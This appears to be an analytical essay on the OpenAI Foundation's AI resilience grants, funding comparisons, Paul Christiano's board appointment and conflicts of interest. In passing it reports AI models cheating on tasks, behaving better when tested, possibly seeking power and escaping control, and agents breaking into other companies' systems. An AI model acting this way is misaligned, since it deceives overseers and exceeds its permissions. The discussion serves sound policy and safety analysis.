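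Zaremba is right that alignment isn't enough. A model that does exactly what its user wants is dangerous if the user wants a pathogen, and one company's safeguards don't bind another. But a fire can't try to evade a sprinkler, whereas he warns that AI models could deceive people or pursue goals their makers never intended. Engineers also made electrical systems themselves safer, for example by adding circuit breakers. The history of electricity therefore supports work on the models as much as on the society around them.

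### How the definition changed

| Date | What "AI resilience" meant | Areas named |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Technical solutions, comparable to cybersecurity | None |
| March 2026 | Preparing for new challenges from more capable AI | Children and youth, biosecurity, model safety |
| June 2026 | An "ecosystem" that limits AI's risks so that society can benefit | Biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety, young people |

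The first description of the program was so brief that the Associated Press, in a December 2025 report carried by Newsday, had to define "AI resilience" for readers as ways to minimize the risks of AI. In March 2026 Taylor named three areas for the program and left out cybersecurity, although he had used it as the model for the idea five months earlier. Zaremba added cybersecurity back in June.

The larger change was from technical solutions to institutions. An "ecosystem" can easily include a study of how chatbots affect children's friendships, which would not ordinarily count as a technical solution. The wider definition probably describes the problem better, and it also allows more kinds of grants to count toward the $25 billion pledge.

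### Defenses against any pathogen

Zaremba wants the biosecurity work to be "pathogen-agnostic", meaning that it should not depend on knowing the pathogen in advance. AI might help attackers design many different pathogens, so vaccines and tests for known threats could fail against the one they release.

Most disease surveillance relies on doctors noticing a familiar set of symptoms or laboratories testing for genetic sequences already on a list. Blueprint Biosecurity, a nonprofit that works on pandemic preparedness, warns that these methods leave societies poorly prepared for new or engineered pathogens. It favors metagenomic sequencing, which reads fragments of all the genetic material in a sample.

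The Foundation gave $17.2 million for this kind of detection to SecureBio, a nonprofit that collects wastewater and nasal swabs. SecureBio's software compares the genetic fragments in these samples with known genomes and looks for signs of engineering. One sign would be a fragment that begins like a known virus and continues as something unrelated.

SecureBio needs about 14 days to get from a sample to a usable result and plans to cut this to three days within a year. If infections doubled every three days, an outbreak would grow almost 13-fold in the 11 days saved. The goal seems fairly realistic because most of the improvement should come from faster shipping, automated sample preparation and better use of computing power.

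The grant also pays for more sequencing, up to an average of 80 billion pairs of readings a week. Most of the genetic material in wastewater comes from bacteria and other harmless sources, so a new virus is easy to miss. If one reading in a billion came from the virus, 80 billion readings would include about 80 from it, while one billion might include none. SecureBio's laboratory can already process more than 80 samples a week, but it can't afford the consumables to run at that level.

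SecureBio will add nasal swabs in three more cities, check whether its methods miss any class of virus, and pay outside experts to look for ways an attacker could evade the system. Protecting a whole country would take much more money, as SecureBio acknowledges, and an early warning helps only if health officials act on it. The work is still a good use of charitable funds, because governments are more likely to pay for a national system once they know that it works and what it costs.

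The other defenses on Zaremba's list would limit the harm from an outbreak:

- **Protective equipment**, such as a well-fitting respirator, filters out airborne particles whichever pathogen they carry.
- **Indoor air cleaning** removes or kills airborne pathogens with ventilation, filters or ultraviolet light. It can protect people before anyone has detected an outbreak.
- **Medical countermeasures** include drugs and vaccines. Most of them target a particular pathogen, so an agnostic approach needs drugs that work against whole families of viruses, or vaccine designs that scientists can adapt quickly.

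He also wants to make it harder for attackers to obtain expertise, equipment and materials. Companies that make DNA to order, for instance, can check each customer and sequence before shipping. The Foundation does not yet appear to have publicly announced a grant for any of this work except detection.

### Cybersecurity for those who can't pay

AI can find flaws in software and help defenders fix them or attackers exploit them. SecureBio cites AI's record in cybersecurity as a warning of what may happen in biology. It reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed within about a month that their models had broken into other companies' real systems during security tests.

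Zaremba expects to put significant resources into important organizations that can't spend heavily on their own protection, as large companies can. He doesn't name any types, but small hospitals, water utilities and local governments are obvious candidates. An AI model might find a hundred weaknesses in a water utility's computers, but someone has to install the fixes without interrupting the water supply, and some old equipment can't be patched. Money for staff may therefore help more than another scanning tool.

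Shared software is another good candidate for charitable funding. In 2014 researchers found a serious flaw, called Heartbleed, in OpenSSL, a free program that protected much of the world's web traffic. The project had one full-time developer and received about $2,000 a year in donations. Companies that depended on it then began to fund its maintenance, but a charity could have done so earlier for very little money.

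The Foundation also wants to prepare for new kinds of attack that artificial general intelligence might make possible. No recipients of its cybersecurity grants appear to have been publicly named. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* and *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describe the company's own programs for defenders, which are separate from the Foundation's giving.

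### AI model safety

AI companies already spend a lot on the safety of their own models. Zaremba wants the Foundation to strengthen safety work outside those companies in three ways.

First, independent evaluators would test whether a model is truthful and reliable and does what people intend. An evaluator might give a model a task it could complete by cheating, then check whether it cheats and whether it admits it. Outsiders have less reason than a developer to be lenient, though they depend on the developer for access. According to Inside Philanthropy, Zaremba has also urged rival laboratories to test one another's models. OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of one such exchange in August 2025.

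Second, public infrastructure would verify that models are safe in actual use. A test result is worth little if the company later changes the model or connects it to tools that the evaluators never saw. Zaremba doesn't describe this infrastructure, but it could include technical proof that the model a company runs is the one evaluators tested.

Third, the Foundation would pay for alignment research that any developer could use. Taylor's March plan also included stronger industry standards. The nonprofit had funded such research through the Superalignment grants, but no recipient under the new program appears to have been named publicly. People disagree about whether model safety deserves more of the money than the other three areas.

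### AI's effect on young people

The Foundation's one known grant in this area went to the Youth AI Safety Institute. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media and technology for families, launched the institute on May 5 (Common Sense Media, 2026). The institute sets standards for AI that children use, tests products against them and publishes the results. It compares its work to car crash tests.

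The institute also plans to release tests that AI developers can run on their own models. These would help developers fix problems before children encounter them, but could also lead developers to train models to pass the tests without making the models much safer. A chatbot's rating can go out of date quickly because its maker can change the model overnight. Tech Policy Press reports that Common Sense Media has already rated ChatGPT-5 "high risk" and Anthropic's Claude "moderate risk".

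A CNN report carried by KRDO puts the institute's starting budget at $20 million a year. The Foundation's share is not public. The other funders include Anthropic, Pinterest and several wealthy individuals. Common Sense Media keeps sole control of the findings, but it is still an open question whether such funding can influence evaluators of OpenAI's products in the company's interest.

Zaremba's first priority here is research, since families and schools are making decisions about AI with little evidence. Common Sense Media found that 37 percent of tweens and teens had discussed their feelings or personal problems with AI, but that figure doesn't measure whether doing so harms them. Lonely children may turn to chatbots more often, so researchers who only compared users with non-users could mistake loneliness for an effect of the chatbot. They would need to follow the same children over time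 or run experiments. The Berkman Klein Center's *Announcing New Research Initiative Focused on AI and Youth Safety* (2026) describes a Harvard project, in collaboration with the institute, on how AI is shaping young people's lives.

### Tracing the $130 million

In June 2026 Zaremba wrote that the Foundation was working to finalize more than $130 million in resilience grants and would share them "soon". He did not say how much would go to each of the four areas.

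| Area | Known recipient | Sum | Part of the $130 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | SecureBio | $17.2 million | Probably |
| Cybersecurity | None | Unknown | Unknown |
| AI model safety | None | Unknown | Unknown |
| Young people | Youth AI Safety Institute | Not public | Unclear, since the institute named the Foundation as a funder four weeks earlier |

The SecureBio grant equals about 13 percent of the $130 million, which leaves at least $112.8 million with no public breakdown by recipient. Model safety's share can't be calculated. If the SecureBio grant is part of the total, that share could be anywhere from zero to about 87 percent.

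On October 1, four months after the essay appeared, the OpenAI Foundation named all 163 recipients in its second People-First round, so it can publish a long list. It may have security reasons to keep some biological and cybersecurity grants private, and other awards may still have been under negotiation. But publishing the total for each area would reveal nothing dangerous and would show how much of the money goes to model safety.

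Several other OpenAI grants appear to come from the company, though they are easy to mistake for the Foundation's. In February 2026 OpenAI announced $7.5 million for The Alignment Project, a fund created by the UK AI Security Institute for independent research. In November it pledged $2 million for research on children, according to OpenAI's *Supporting research on AI and children's safety*. Scientific American's *OpenAI funds research to try to stop AI from being used to make bioweapons* reports a grant to the Nuclear Threat Initiative for an international system to share warnings about biological threats from AI. Counting these grants as the Foundation's would make its safety giving look larger than the evidence supports.

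### Did testing bodies work without the law?

Zaremba credits testing bodies with helping to make electricity safe, but doesn't discuss who paid for them or why manufacturers cooperated. Fire insurers, who wanted fewer fires and claims, paid for the start of Underwriters Laboratories. William Merrill, an engineer who had gone to Chicago to inspect electrical equipment at the 1893 world's fair, opened the laboratory in 1894. Manufacturers later paid it for tests and for the use of its label, and in time these fees covered its costs.

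Underwriters Laboratories had no legal power, but insurers and cities gave manufacturers reason to seek its label. An insurer could charge more for a building with unapproved wiring or refuse to cover it. Many cities adopted the National Electrical Code, first published in 1897, as local law, and their inspectors commonly accepted the label as evidence that a product was safe. In many places, a manufacturer could legally ignore the laboratory, but would have had trouble selling its products.

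Independent AI testers have weaker support than electrical testers had. No city inspector can block an untested chatbot, and insurers may not want to play the role for AI that they once played for electricity. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that several large insurers had asked US regulators to let them exclude AI-related losses from some policies.

Voluntary standards can go unmet for decades, as happened with fire hydrants. During the great Baltimore fire of 1904, crews from other cities arrived with hoses that didn't fit the local hydrants. Experts soon agreed on a national standard, but a century later Momar Seck and David Evans, in a study for the US standards agency NIST, found that only 18 of 48 large cities had hydrants that met it. Each city had to pay for its own replacements, and benefited mostly in the rare fires when it needed its neighbors' help. AI companies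 have a similar reason to delay adopting a strict safety standard, because each would bear its own costs while everyone shared the benefits.

Crash tests are a more encouraging example. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US car insurers fund, has no legal power. In 2012 it introduced a harder test in which only the front corner of a car hits a barrier, and three of the first 11 luxury cars scored "good" or "acceptable". Manufacturers then redesigned many of their models. Public ratings worked because buyers could compare cars and cared about their own families' safety, so they may also work for AI products that parents choose. Ratings would do less to prevent an engineered pandemic, because most of the victims would not be the AI company's customers.

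Supporters of youth testing sometimes compare AI to products that have to meet legal standards, as in Tech Policy Press' *We Make Sure Kids' Pajamas Are Safe. Why Not Their AI?* Federal rules from the 1970s require children's sleepwear to resist fire. Many manufacturers initially met them by adding Tris, a chemical that regulators banned from children's clothing in 1977 as a likely cause of cancer. Regulators would have done better to learn more about the treatments before setting the rule, which supports Zaremba's decision to begin with research on young people.

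Even a respected label can be wrong. A New Jersey court found that Federal Pacific Electric had knowingly sold circuit breakers it had not tested to the Underwriters Laboratories standards shown on their labels. AI evaluators face a further problem, since a model may detect that it is being tested and behave better during the test.

In his essay, Zaremba calls for independent evaluation, industry coordination and broad safety standards, but he doesn't propose that governments make any standard compulsory. The Foundation can pay for better tests and the research behind them. Evaluators would probably also need backing like that which insurers and city inspectors gave Underwriters Laboratories if they are to restrain a company that wants to ignore the results.

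## Whether AI safety should come first

When Taylor announced the $25 billion pledge in October 2025, he said it would fund health and AI resilience but did not commit any of it to AI model safety in particular. People who thought the nonprofit existed to prevent an AI disaster objected within days.

In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* (2025), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, argued that safety should come first. He called curing diseases "a generally worthy cause that is highly off mission". He was also critical of the plan for resilience, which Altman had described as covering technical safety, economic effects, cybersecurity "and much more". Mowshowitz thought that under such a broad definition, the money could end up going to ordinary charity. He assumed resilience would get about $12 billion and expected most of it to go to sensible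 precautions that wouldn't decide whether AGI turns out well.

Someone who thinks AI safety should come first can still care a great deal about health. If people lose control of AI, they also lose the benefit of any new Alzheimer's drug. A cure also has many possible funders, including companies that would profit from it, whereas few donors pay for research that every developer can use to control AI.

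David Manheim comes closest to arguing for health first. In *$1 billion is not enough* (2026), he mainly wanted the Foundation to give much faster, but he also denied that it should save money for alignment. He argued that the company has a duty to build AI safely, so the Foundation should demand that work and let the company pay for it. GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, can save a life for around $5,000 and could use much more money. At that price, $1 billion would save 200,000 people. Manheim accepted that the price would rise as the cheapest opportunities ran out, perhaps to $6,000, at which $1 billion would still save about 167,000.

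But his argument supports proven treatments in poor countries, while the Foundation's largest health programs pay for research. A discovery can help patients for generations, but any given research project may find nothing.

Leaders of community groups base their case on who owns the money. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation told the Chronicle of Philanthropy that California's earlier fights over health insurers established that a nonprofit's assets belong to the public, not to its founders. If so, the public has a good claim to help choose the causes, and many people will choose problems they already have, such as a lost job or a school that doesn't know how to handle chatbots. Joseph Tomás McKellar's organizing network, PICO California, received $450,000 in the first People-First round, and he said this "should only be the beginning". He would benefit if the Foundation agreed,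 just as many safety researchers would benefit if it took Mowshowitz's advice.

The Foundation prefers a broad portfolio. Zaremba's essay treats alignment as one part of a larger problem, and he says he chose his four resilience areas for their large, near-term risks and the chance of immediate impact. In its August call for staff, the Foundation argued that spreading AI's benefits would take "more than advances in AI itself". The best reason for a portfolio is that nobody knows which danger will arrive first or which grants will work. The best opportunities in any one field also run out. But the Foundation hasn't said how much weight it gives each area, so it could justify almost any set of grants as part of a portfolio.

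### Does the mission decide it?

The Foundation's mission is too broad to legally require it to put safety first. Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who campaigned against the restructuring, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2025 that resilience was a more relevant goal for the pledge than the ones OpenAI had first suggested.

Mowshowitz's complaint makes more sense as a claim about priorities. To "ensure" that AGI benefits humanity requires first preventing it from causing a catastrophe. But "all of humanity" includes farmers and patients who may see no benefit unless someone pays to bring it to them.

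A charity with no interest in AGI would also want to make most of the Foundation's health and community grants, so other donors could plausibly fund them. Much of the research on controlling AI would not interest such a charity, which gives the Foundation a special reason to pay for it. This comparison doesn't show which grants would do more good, however.

### How neglected is AI safety?

The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a July 2026 digest for grant seekers, collects the best recent figures. They are rough, and some money is counted twice because funders give to one another.

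| Funder | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Unclear, since some grants aren't public | More than double 2025 |
| Longview Philanthropy | Over $60 million | About $354 million, if the second half matches the first |
| Macroscopic | Less than a third of the 2026 figure | Up to $100 million, including other causes |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | About $34 million, 86 percent of it for AI | $20 million to $40 million |
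| Lightcone Commons | None | About $20 million in its first round |

The 2025 figure for the fourth funder comes from *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, a breakdown on the Effective Altruism Forum.

Without Coefficient, the 2026 column comes to about $500 million, and several smaller funds add perhaps $40 million. The bulletin calls Coefficient the biggest funder "by far". If Coefficient gives at least as much as Longview, donors will provide about $900 million for AI safety in 2026. This estimate could easily be several hundred million dollars too high or too low, and it leaves out governments, the AI companies' own spending and the OpenAI Foundation.

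The same digest credits the OpenAI Foundation with $130 million in safety grants, but that figure covers all four resilience areas, not only model safety.

Donors neglect safety much less than they did when Taylor made the pledge. Longview moved about three times as much in the first half of 2026 as in all of 2025. More money may follow. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. If safety got 5 percent of that, its funding would roughly triple without any help from the Foundation. So far, though, nearly all large safety donors are people who have cared about the subject for years.

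### How much could the field use well?

More money helps only if it can be spent well. A reader who replied to *$1 billion is not enough* on the forum LessWrong thought it was close to impossible to give away $10 billion productively. They also worried that billions for AI safety would attract fraud and mediocre research, and make good work harder to find. Tobias Häberli, replying on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that Coefficient started in 2014 and didn't direct more than $1 billion in a single year, across all its causes, until 2025.

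Manheim answered that the Foundation could hire experienced grantmakers or give through organizations that already have them. But he agreed that it is hard to give well in fields that aren't established, such as AI safety. He finds global health much easier because it has mature ways to measure results.

The number of researchers is one limit on how much money AI safety can use. Stephen McAleese estimated that about 1,100 people worked full time on AI safety in 2025. If each additional researcher cost $500,000 a year, including support and computing, an extra $1 billion a year would pay for 2,000 more, nearly twice the number already in the field. Training fellowships turn away most applicants, so there are plenty of candidates, but the field doesn't have enough experienced people to supervise that many beginners at once.

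Some safety work can use more money without needing as many new people. Experiments on large models need a lot of computing power, and some biosecurity laboratories could process more samples if they had money for supplies. Established groups can also handle large grants. Redwood Research, which OpenAI brought in to investigate after its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, is funded by a $36 million grant from Coefficient, Stan reports.

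*AI safety philanthropic capital* (PierreChuzeville, 2026) describes a possible "funding shock" and models how much money the field could use. A few hundred million dollars more for model safety in the first year seems realistic. The full $1 billion would probably take several years to spend well, unless much of it went to biosecurity and cybersecurity.

### What an extra billion a year would buy

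The argument that safety is neglected can be put into numbers by comparing an extra $1 billion a year for AI safety with the same sum for medical research. The comparison rests on four assumptions:

1. Donors already give $900 million a year to AI safety.
2. The budget of the NIH, about $48 billion a year, stands for US medical research. This leaves out drug companies, which spend more than the NIH does, just as the first figure leaves out AI companies.
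3. No other donor or government cuts its spending in response.
4. Each doubling of a field's money brings the same benefit, so an extra dollar does less in a field that already has many.

The extra $1 billion would more than double safety funding, but it would raise the medical research budget by about 2 percent, an amount the NIH spends in roughly eight days.

Given the fourth assumption and these figures, the two uses of the $1 billion would be equally good if doubling medical research were worth about 36 times as much as doubling safety funding. The table shows how this break-even point changes if safety already has more money, or if the field wastes most of the extra sum.

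| Safety funding already available | Amount of the extra $1 billion used well | How many times more a doubling of medical research must be worth |
|---|---|---|
| $900 million | All of it | 36 |
| $900 million | $300 million | 14 |
| $3 billion | All of it | 14 |
| $3 billion | $300 million | 5 |

Safety has a large advantage in the first row and a much smaller one in the last. The last row is plausible because Berger's forecast would bring safety funding to about $3 billion. If the risk from AI is low, medical research could easily exceed a factor of five, because doubling the NIH's budget would probably save a great many lives.

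The calculation also understates what health grants could achieve, because it treats them as average additions to the NIH budget. A good grantmaker would look for neglected work, such as trials of drugs whose patents have expired. The Foundation should therefore do better than the average, but it would have to do many times better to change the first row.

### Should grants or the company do the work?

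There are good reasons for Manheim's view that the company should pay for alignment. The Foundation appoints the company's board, so it can press for safer models without spending its own money. If it paid for research the company would otherwise have done, it would be subsidizing the company. Mowshowitz similarly thinks the Foundation's control rights, if they last and the directors use them wisely, matter more than its share of the profits.

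The company's record gives some reason for doubt. It dissolved its Superalignment team in 2024 and, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, broke up that seven-person team in early 2026. The mission alignment team's job was to promote the mission, so disbanding it isn't evidence of a cut in technical safety research, but it shows how easily a company can reorganize work that its customers don't pay for.

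A company can't credibly provide independent evaluation of its own models. It also has little reason to pay for research that mainly helps its competitors. It would make sense for the company to pay to make its own models safe and for the Foundation to pay outsiders to check them.

Third, the Foundation could spend money on using its control over OpenAI. Hiring thirty technical experts to work only for its safety committee would cost $30 million a year, at $1 million each including support. That is 3 percent of the first billion, and it might do more for safety than a much larger research program.

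### Paul Christiano joins the board

On September 9, 2026, the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and its Safety and Security Committee. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, founded the Alignment Research Center and advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* reported that he was also joining the company's board, but he has no vote there.

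He published his reasons the same day. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he argues first that AI systems may soon do AI research without people. OpenAI has predicted that this might be possible within 18 months, while he thinks it could take anywhere from several months to several years. Each generation of these systems could then build a better one. Within six months, the field might make more progress in its methods than it has since the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, appeared in 2017.

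His second point is that rewarding AI agents for success, as developers do in training, could teach them to seek power, escape human control and hide what they have done. If companies build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) without better alignment, he expects people to lose control of it permanently, and then "most people could die".

He attached numbers to this warning and gave higher ones in November, in a lecture in Toronto and on a podcast.

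| Date in 2026 | What the estimate covers | Period | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 9 | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | One year | 4 percent |
| September 9 | The same | Three years | 15 percent |
| November 10 | AI misalignment ends normal life through death, enslavement or collateral damage | One year | Perhaps 20 percent |
| November 10 | AI takeover, if developers go as fast as they can | Not given | About even |
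| November 16 | AI takeover | One year | Nearer 10 percent than 1 percent |
| November 16 | Superintelligence, if the industry doesn't slow down | One year | Perhaps one in three |

These estimates measure different things. The 20 percent, for example, includes harm short of a takeover, so it doesn't contradict the 10 percent. But Christiano's estimate of the most serious outcome within a year seems to have at least doubled in two months. He had warned that his figures expressed a personal belief and weren't precise or stable.

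Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Paul Christiano now wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft. Christiano thinks this could take six to 12 months and admits few others share his view. He also doubts that any single current approach has a better than even chance of keeping superintelligence under control (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

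Other experts think the danger is smaller or further away. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, the median answer was a 5 percent chance that AI would eventually cause human extinction or something similarly severe. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton argued in 2025 that AI would take decades to transform the economy and that such estimates are too unreliable to guide policy. They favored policies that build resilience. AI's abilities have grown very quickly since then, but their argument was mainly about how fast people and institutions adopt new technology.

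Even a small reduction in the risk of an AI takeover could outweigh the health benefits. Suppose a takeover would kill half of the world's eight billion people. GiveWell's charities might save 200,000 lives with $1 billion. To match that, $1 billion of safety work would have to lower the chance of a takeover by only 0.005 percentage points, say from 15 percent to 14.995 percent.

This arithmetic persuades many people who put safety first. Others distrust the whole approach because nobody could measure a change that small. The effect might even be harmful. Christiano helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgments of their answers. He did so as alignment research, but the method also helped turn language models into popular products and so probably sped up the race to build them.

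### How people received the appointment

Taylor praised Christiano's work as "rigorous and focused on the hardest questions", and the OpenAI Foundation called him an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards were adequate. Some AI safety researchers feared that a tie to OpenAI would make him less candid about the company, while others trusted him to resign and explain why if the committee turned out to be powerless.

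At the Toronto lecture, he told the audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most of them (Gibbs, 2026, in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*). This drew a different criticism from Wilkins (2026), who, in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved” in One Year*, thought the speaker's place on the board undermined the warning and asked why researchers who believed such things weren't "ripping the wires out of the walls".

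That objection is weak, because OpenAI would go on building models if he left. The worry about candor is more serious, but joining has not kept him quiet so far. In his statement, he said the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. In November he said unsophisticated intruders had recently got into OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems. But he was speaking as a private citizen and didn't reveal what the rest of the board thinks.

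The appointment has also deprived the government of a leading expert's help in evaluating AI models. He keeps his government post but takes no part there in any evaluation of AI models or in OpenAI matters.

### Oversight of models and control of grants

Christiano's committee oversees models, and the Foundation's announcement gives it no part in grantmaking. It can stop a release even when the model meets OpenAI's own risk limits, and it is not allowed to consider profits, competition or market timing. Whitmer's interviewers at 80,000 Hours concluded that it had real power but might lack the will to use it. Stopping a release would do little about the danger that worries Christiano most, which could arise while a company uses an unreleased model internally for research. The committee can also review development, so it could examine such work before a release.

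As one of the Foundation's 11 directors, he can vote on any grant that comes before the full board, though he would have to stay out of the vote if his own Alignment Research Center applied for money. His statement doesn't mention grants. In it, he puts his hopes in developers' conduct, shared safety standards and agreements between countries. So his arrival isn't evidence that the Foundation will spend more on model safety.

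His timetable still affects which grants make sense. If the danger is one to three years away, a research project that reports in 2030 will be too late. Quick support for evaluators and security would be a better choice, as would proven health programs that save lives this year.

### What evidence would change minds

People who think AI safety should come first should become less confident if new donors fill the funding gap, or if the large grants of 2026 produce little useful research. Their case would also be weaker if AI agents did important work for several years without trying to escape control.

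A serious incident in which a company lost control of a model should weigh heavily with people who would put health first. So should proof that outside safety research had changed how companies train their models. The Alzheimer's grants will also provide evidence. If they show that AI helps researchers find good drug candidates but trials take as long as ever, the Foundation would have less reason to spend so much on research and more reason to fund treatments that already work.

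The case for funding communities depends partly on whether local groups achieve more with the money and partly on how soon AI displaces large numbers of workers. A good evaluation of the People-First grants could answer the first question. Evidence on these questions will not persuade someone who thinks the public should choose the causes because the money belongs to the public.

The Foundation's own position is the hardest to test. It could publish what share of its money goes to each area, why, and what events would lead it to change those shares. Until it does, outsiders can't tell whether its mix of grants reflects a judgment about the risks or only the order in which it hired its program heads.

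## Whether the grants serve the company

Some critics suspect that the Foundation chooses grants that help the company. Catherine Bracy of TechEquity told the Chronicle of Philanthropy that the Foundation was "a glorified corporate social responsibility program", whether it spent $50 million or $50 billion. Nearly all the grants that might help the company also help someone else. A grant that helps the company can be lawful, depending mostly on how the directors reached the decision and whether the company's gain was its purpose or a side effect.

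### Conflict of interest and the law

A person who must make a decision for one party has a conflict of interest if a stake in another party, or a duty to it, could sway that decision. Having a conflict isn't misconduct. A hospital trustee who owns a building firm has one as soon as the hospital needs a new wing. She handles it properly by disclosing it and recusing herself, which means letting the other trustees choose the builder.

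The duty of loyalty requires directors to put the charity first. In *Weinberger v. UOP* (1983), the Delaware Supreme Court held that someone who sits on two boards owes full loyalty to both, and that serving on one doesn't reduce the duty to the other. Nine of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they have this conflict whenever the two make a deal. Delaware law protects such a deal if informed directors without a conflict approve it in good faith, or if its terms are fair. Since 2025, if most of the board has a conflict, that approval has had to come from a committee of at least two directors who don't. If the nine stepped aside, Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano would meet that minimum, which Kolter alone could not have done before Christiano joined in September 2026.

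Most grants go to an outside charity and involve no deal with the company, so the conflict is indirect and the directors can usually vote. The rule on private benefit matters more for these grants. A charity may benefit a private party only incidentally, so the gain must be an unavoidable by-product of the charitable work and small compared with the public benefit. The IRS once approved a charity that cleaned up a public lake, even though lakefront homeowners also gained, because nobody could clean the lake without helping them.

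In 1989, however, the US Tax Court denied tax-exempt status to the American Campaign Academy, a school for political campaign workers. Its teaching was ordinary, but nearly all its graduates went to work for Republicans, and the court decided that the school served the party. A Foundation program that taught city employees about AI in general would probably pass this test. One that taught them only to use ChatGPT would raise the same concern as the academy. The Foundation owns about a quarter of the company, so other shareholders would get most of the gain from new ChatGPT users.

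A charity that provides substantial private benefit can lose its tax exemption, a penalty so severe that the IRS seldom uses it. Congress therefore added a tax that applies when an insider gets more from a charity than they give in return. If a director charged the Foundation $1 million for advice worth $600,000, the director would have to repay the extra $400,000 with interest and pay a 25 percent tax on it, or $100,000. Failing to repay in time would add a 200 percent tax, or $800,000. Fellow directors who knowingly approved the deal would owe a 10 percent tax, up to $20,000 per deal.

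This tax works well against directors who enrich themselves, but poorly against grants that help the company. The company almost certainly doesn't count as an insider automatically, because the Foundation's insiders would have to hold more than 35 percent of the company's votes. The IRS could still argue that the company is an insider because it has substantial influence over the Foundation, but the IRS would have to prove that influence from the facts.

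### People with ties to both

| Person | Role at the Foundation | Tie to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor | Chairs the board | Chairs the company's board |
| Sam Altman | Director | Chief executive |
| Adam D'Angelo, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Paul Nakasone, Adebayo Ogunlesi, Nicole Seligman, David Vélez, Robin Vince | Directors | Vote on the company's board |
| Zico Kolter | Director, chairs the safety committee | Non-voting observer |
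| Paul Christiano | Director, safety committee member | Non-voting observer; worked there from 2017 to 2021 |
| Wojciech Zaremba | Heads AI resilience | Co-founder, on its staff until March 2026 |
| Anna Makanju | Heads civil society and philanthropy | Former vice president |
| Jeff Arnold | Director of operations | Early employee |

OpenAI defends the shared boards as a way to keep the mission and commercial success moving together and to avoid "fragmented governance". The argument is reasonable for controlling a company, because people who can stop a model's release are harder to mislead if they also know the business. But it is weak when applied to grants, since a decision about tuberculosis research or a food bank doesn't need to advance anyone's commercial success.

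Vélez, who founded the digital bank Nubank, and Vince, who runs the financial company BNY, joined both boards in July 2026. The OpenAI Foundation mentioned their philanthropy, but Taylor, in welcoming them, emphasized their value "as OpenAI serves more businesses and people around the world". Both banks have publicly described using OpenAI's models. These ties don't disqualify either man from judging a health grant, but a charity seeking directors to supervise its giving would probably have recruited differently.

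Less is known about who owns shares. Altman has repeatedly said he has no direct stake, but in court in May 2026 he confirmed an indirect interest through Y Combinator, the startup investor he used to run, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Before the recapitalization, OpenAI said its independent directors held no equity, but its current description of the structure doesn't repeat this. The Foundation doesn't appear to have said whether Zaremba, Makanju or Arnold still own shares, although early employees of technology companies usually receive some. A program head with a large holding would have a personal reason to avoid grants that might hurt the company.

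OpenAI's tax return for 2024 shows that three of the 12 people it lists had a share in a related company's future growth, provided they kept working there. The return doesn't name them. They were most likely Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and Chris Clark, the only listed people besides Altman who had worked as employees. Clark was the nonprofit's treasurer and secretary at the time.

The nonprofit had a written conflict-of-interest policy in 2024, but the policy isn't public. Its tax return for that year reports no grants to insiders or their businesses and no reportable business deals with them. According to the return, contracts between the nonprofit and its for-profit subsidiaries had to be on terms at least as favorable to the nonprofit as those unrelated parties would agree to.

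These answers cover money and family, but a conflict of interest can arise without either. In December 2023 Altman and John Hope Bryant, who founded the financial literacy charity Operation HOPE, started and co-chaired an AI ethics council. The next year the nonprofit gave Operation HOPE $500,000 for research on AI and economic opportunity. Nothing suggests that Altman gained financially, and the charity has a long record. But he should have left the decision about the grant to others, and outsiders cannot learn whether he did.

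When Taylor launched Sierra, a startup that sells AI agents for customer service, he publicly promised to recuse himself whenever its business might overlap with OpenAI's (Robison, 2024, *OpenAI Chair Bret Taylor says he’ll recuse himself*). That works because Sierra comes up only occasionally. Recusal can't resolve his conflict between the company and the Foundation, because he chairs both and can't step out of every meeting.

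### More use of AI products

The most obvious possible benefit to the company is sales. FarmerChat, an advice app that the Foundation is helping to spread, runs on OpenAI's models. If each of its 2.1 million users asked 50 questions a year and the company earned half a cent per answer, FarmerChat would bring in about $525,000 a year. OpenAI's yearly revenue is well over $10 billion, so these sales would not be a sensible reason to spend charitable money on the app.

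The habits these grants form could be worth more to OpenAI than the sales. In June 2026, Inside Philanthropy described Makanju's program as less about writing checks than about getting AI tools and training to nonprofits. Its grants have since become much larger, but several still encourage organizations to use AI for the first time. The Library Foundation of Los Angeles, a People-First grantee, supports a 73-location library system that gives the public free access to new AI tools, and patrons who learn on one chatbot may later pay for it.

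Cities could become larger customers of OpenAI. In the joint call for cities, the Rockefeller Foundation invited proposals to use "frontier AI solutions," and only a few companies sell frontier models. A grant of up to $2 million might pay for a flood-alert system that a city then runs on a commercial model for ten years. The call would be easier to defend if each proposal had to include the cost of switching to another supplier, or to a free model that the city could run itself.

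### Goodwill, critics and newsrooms

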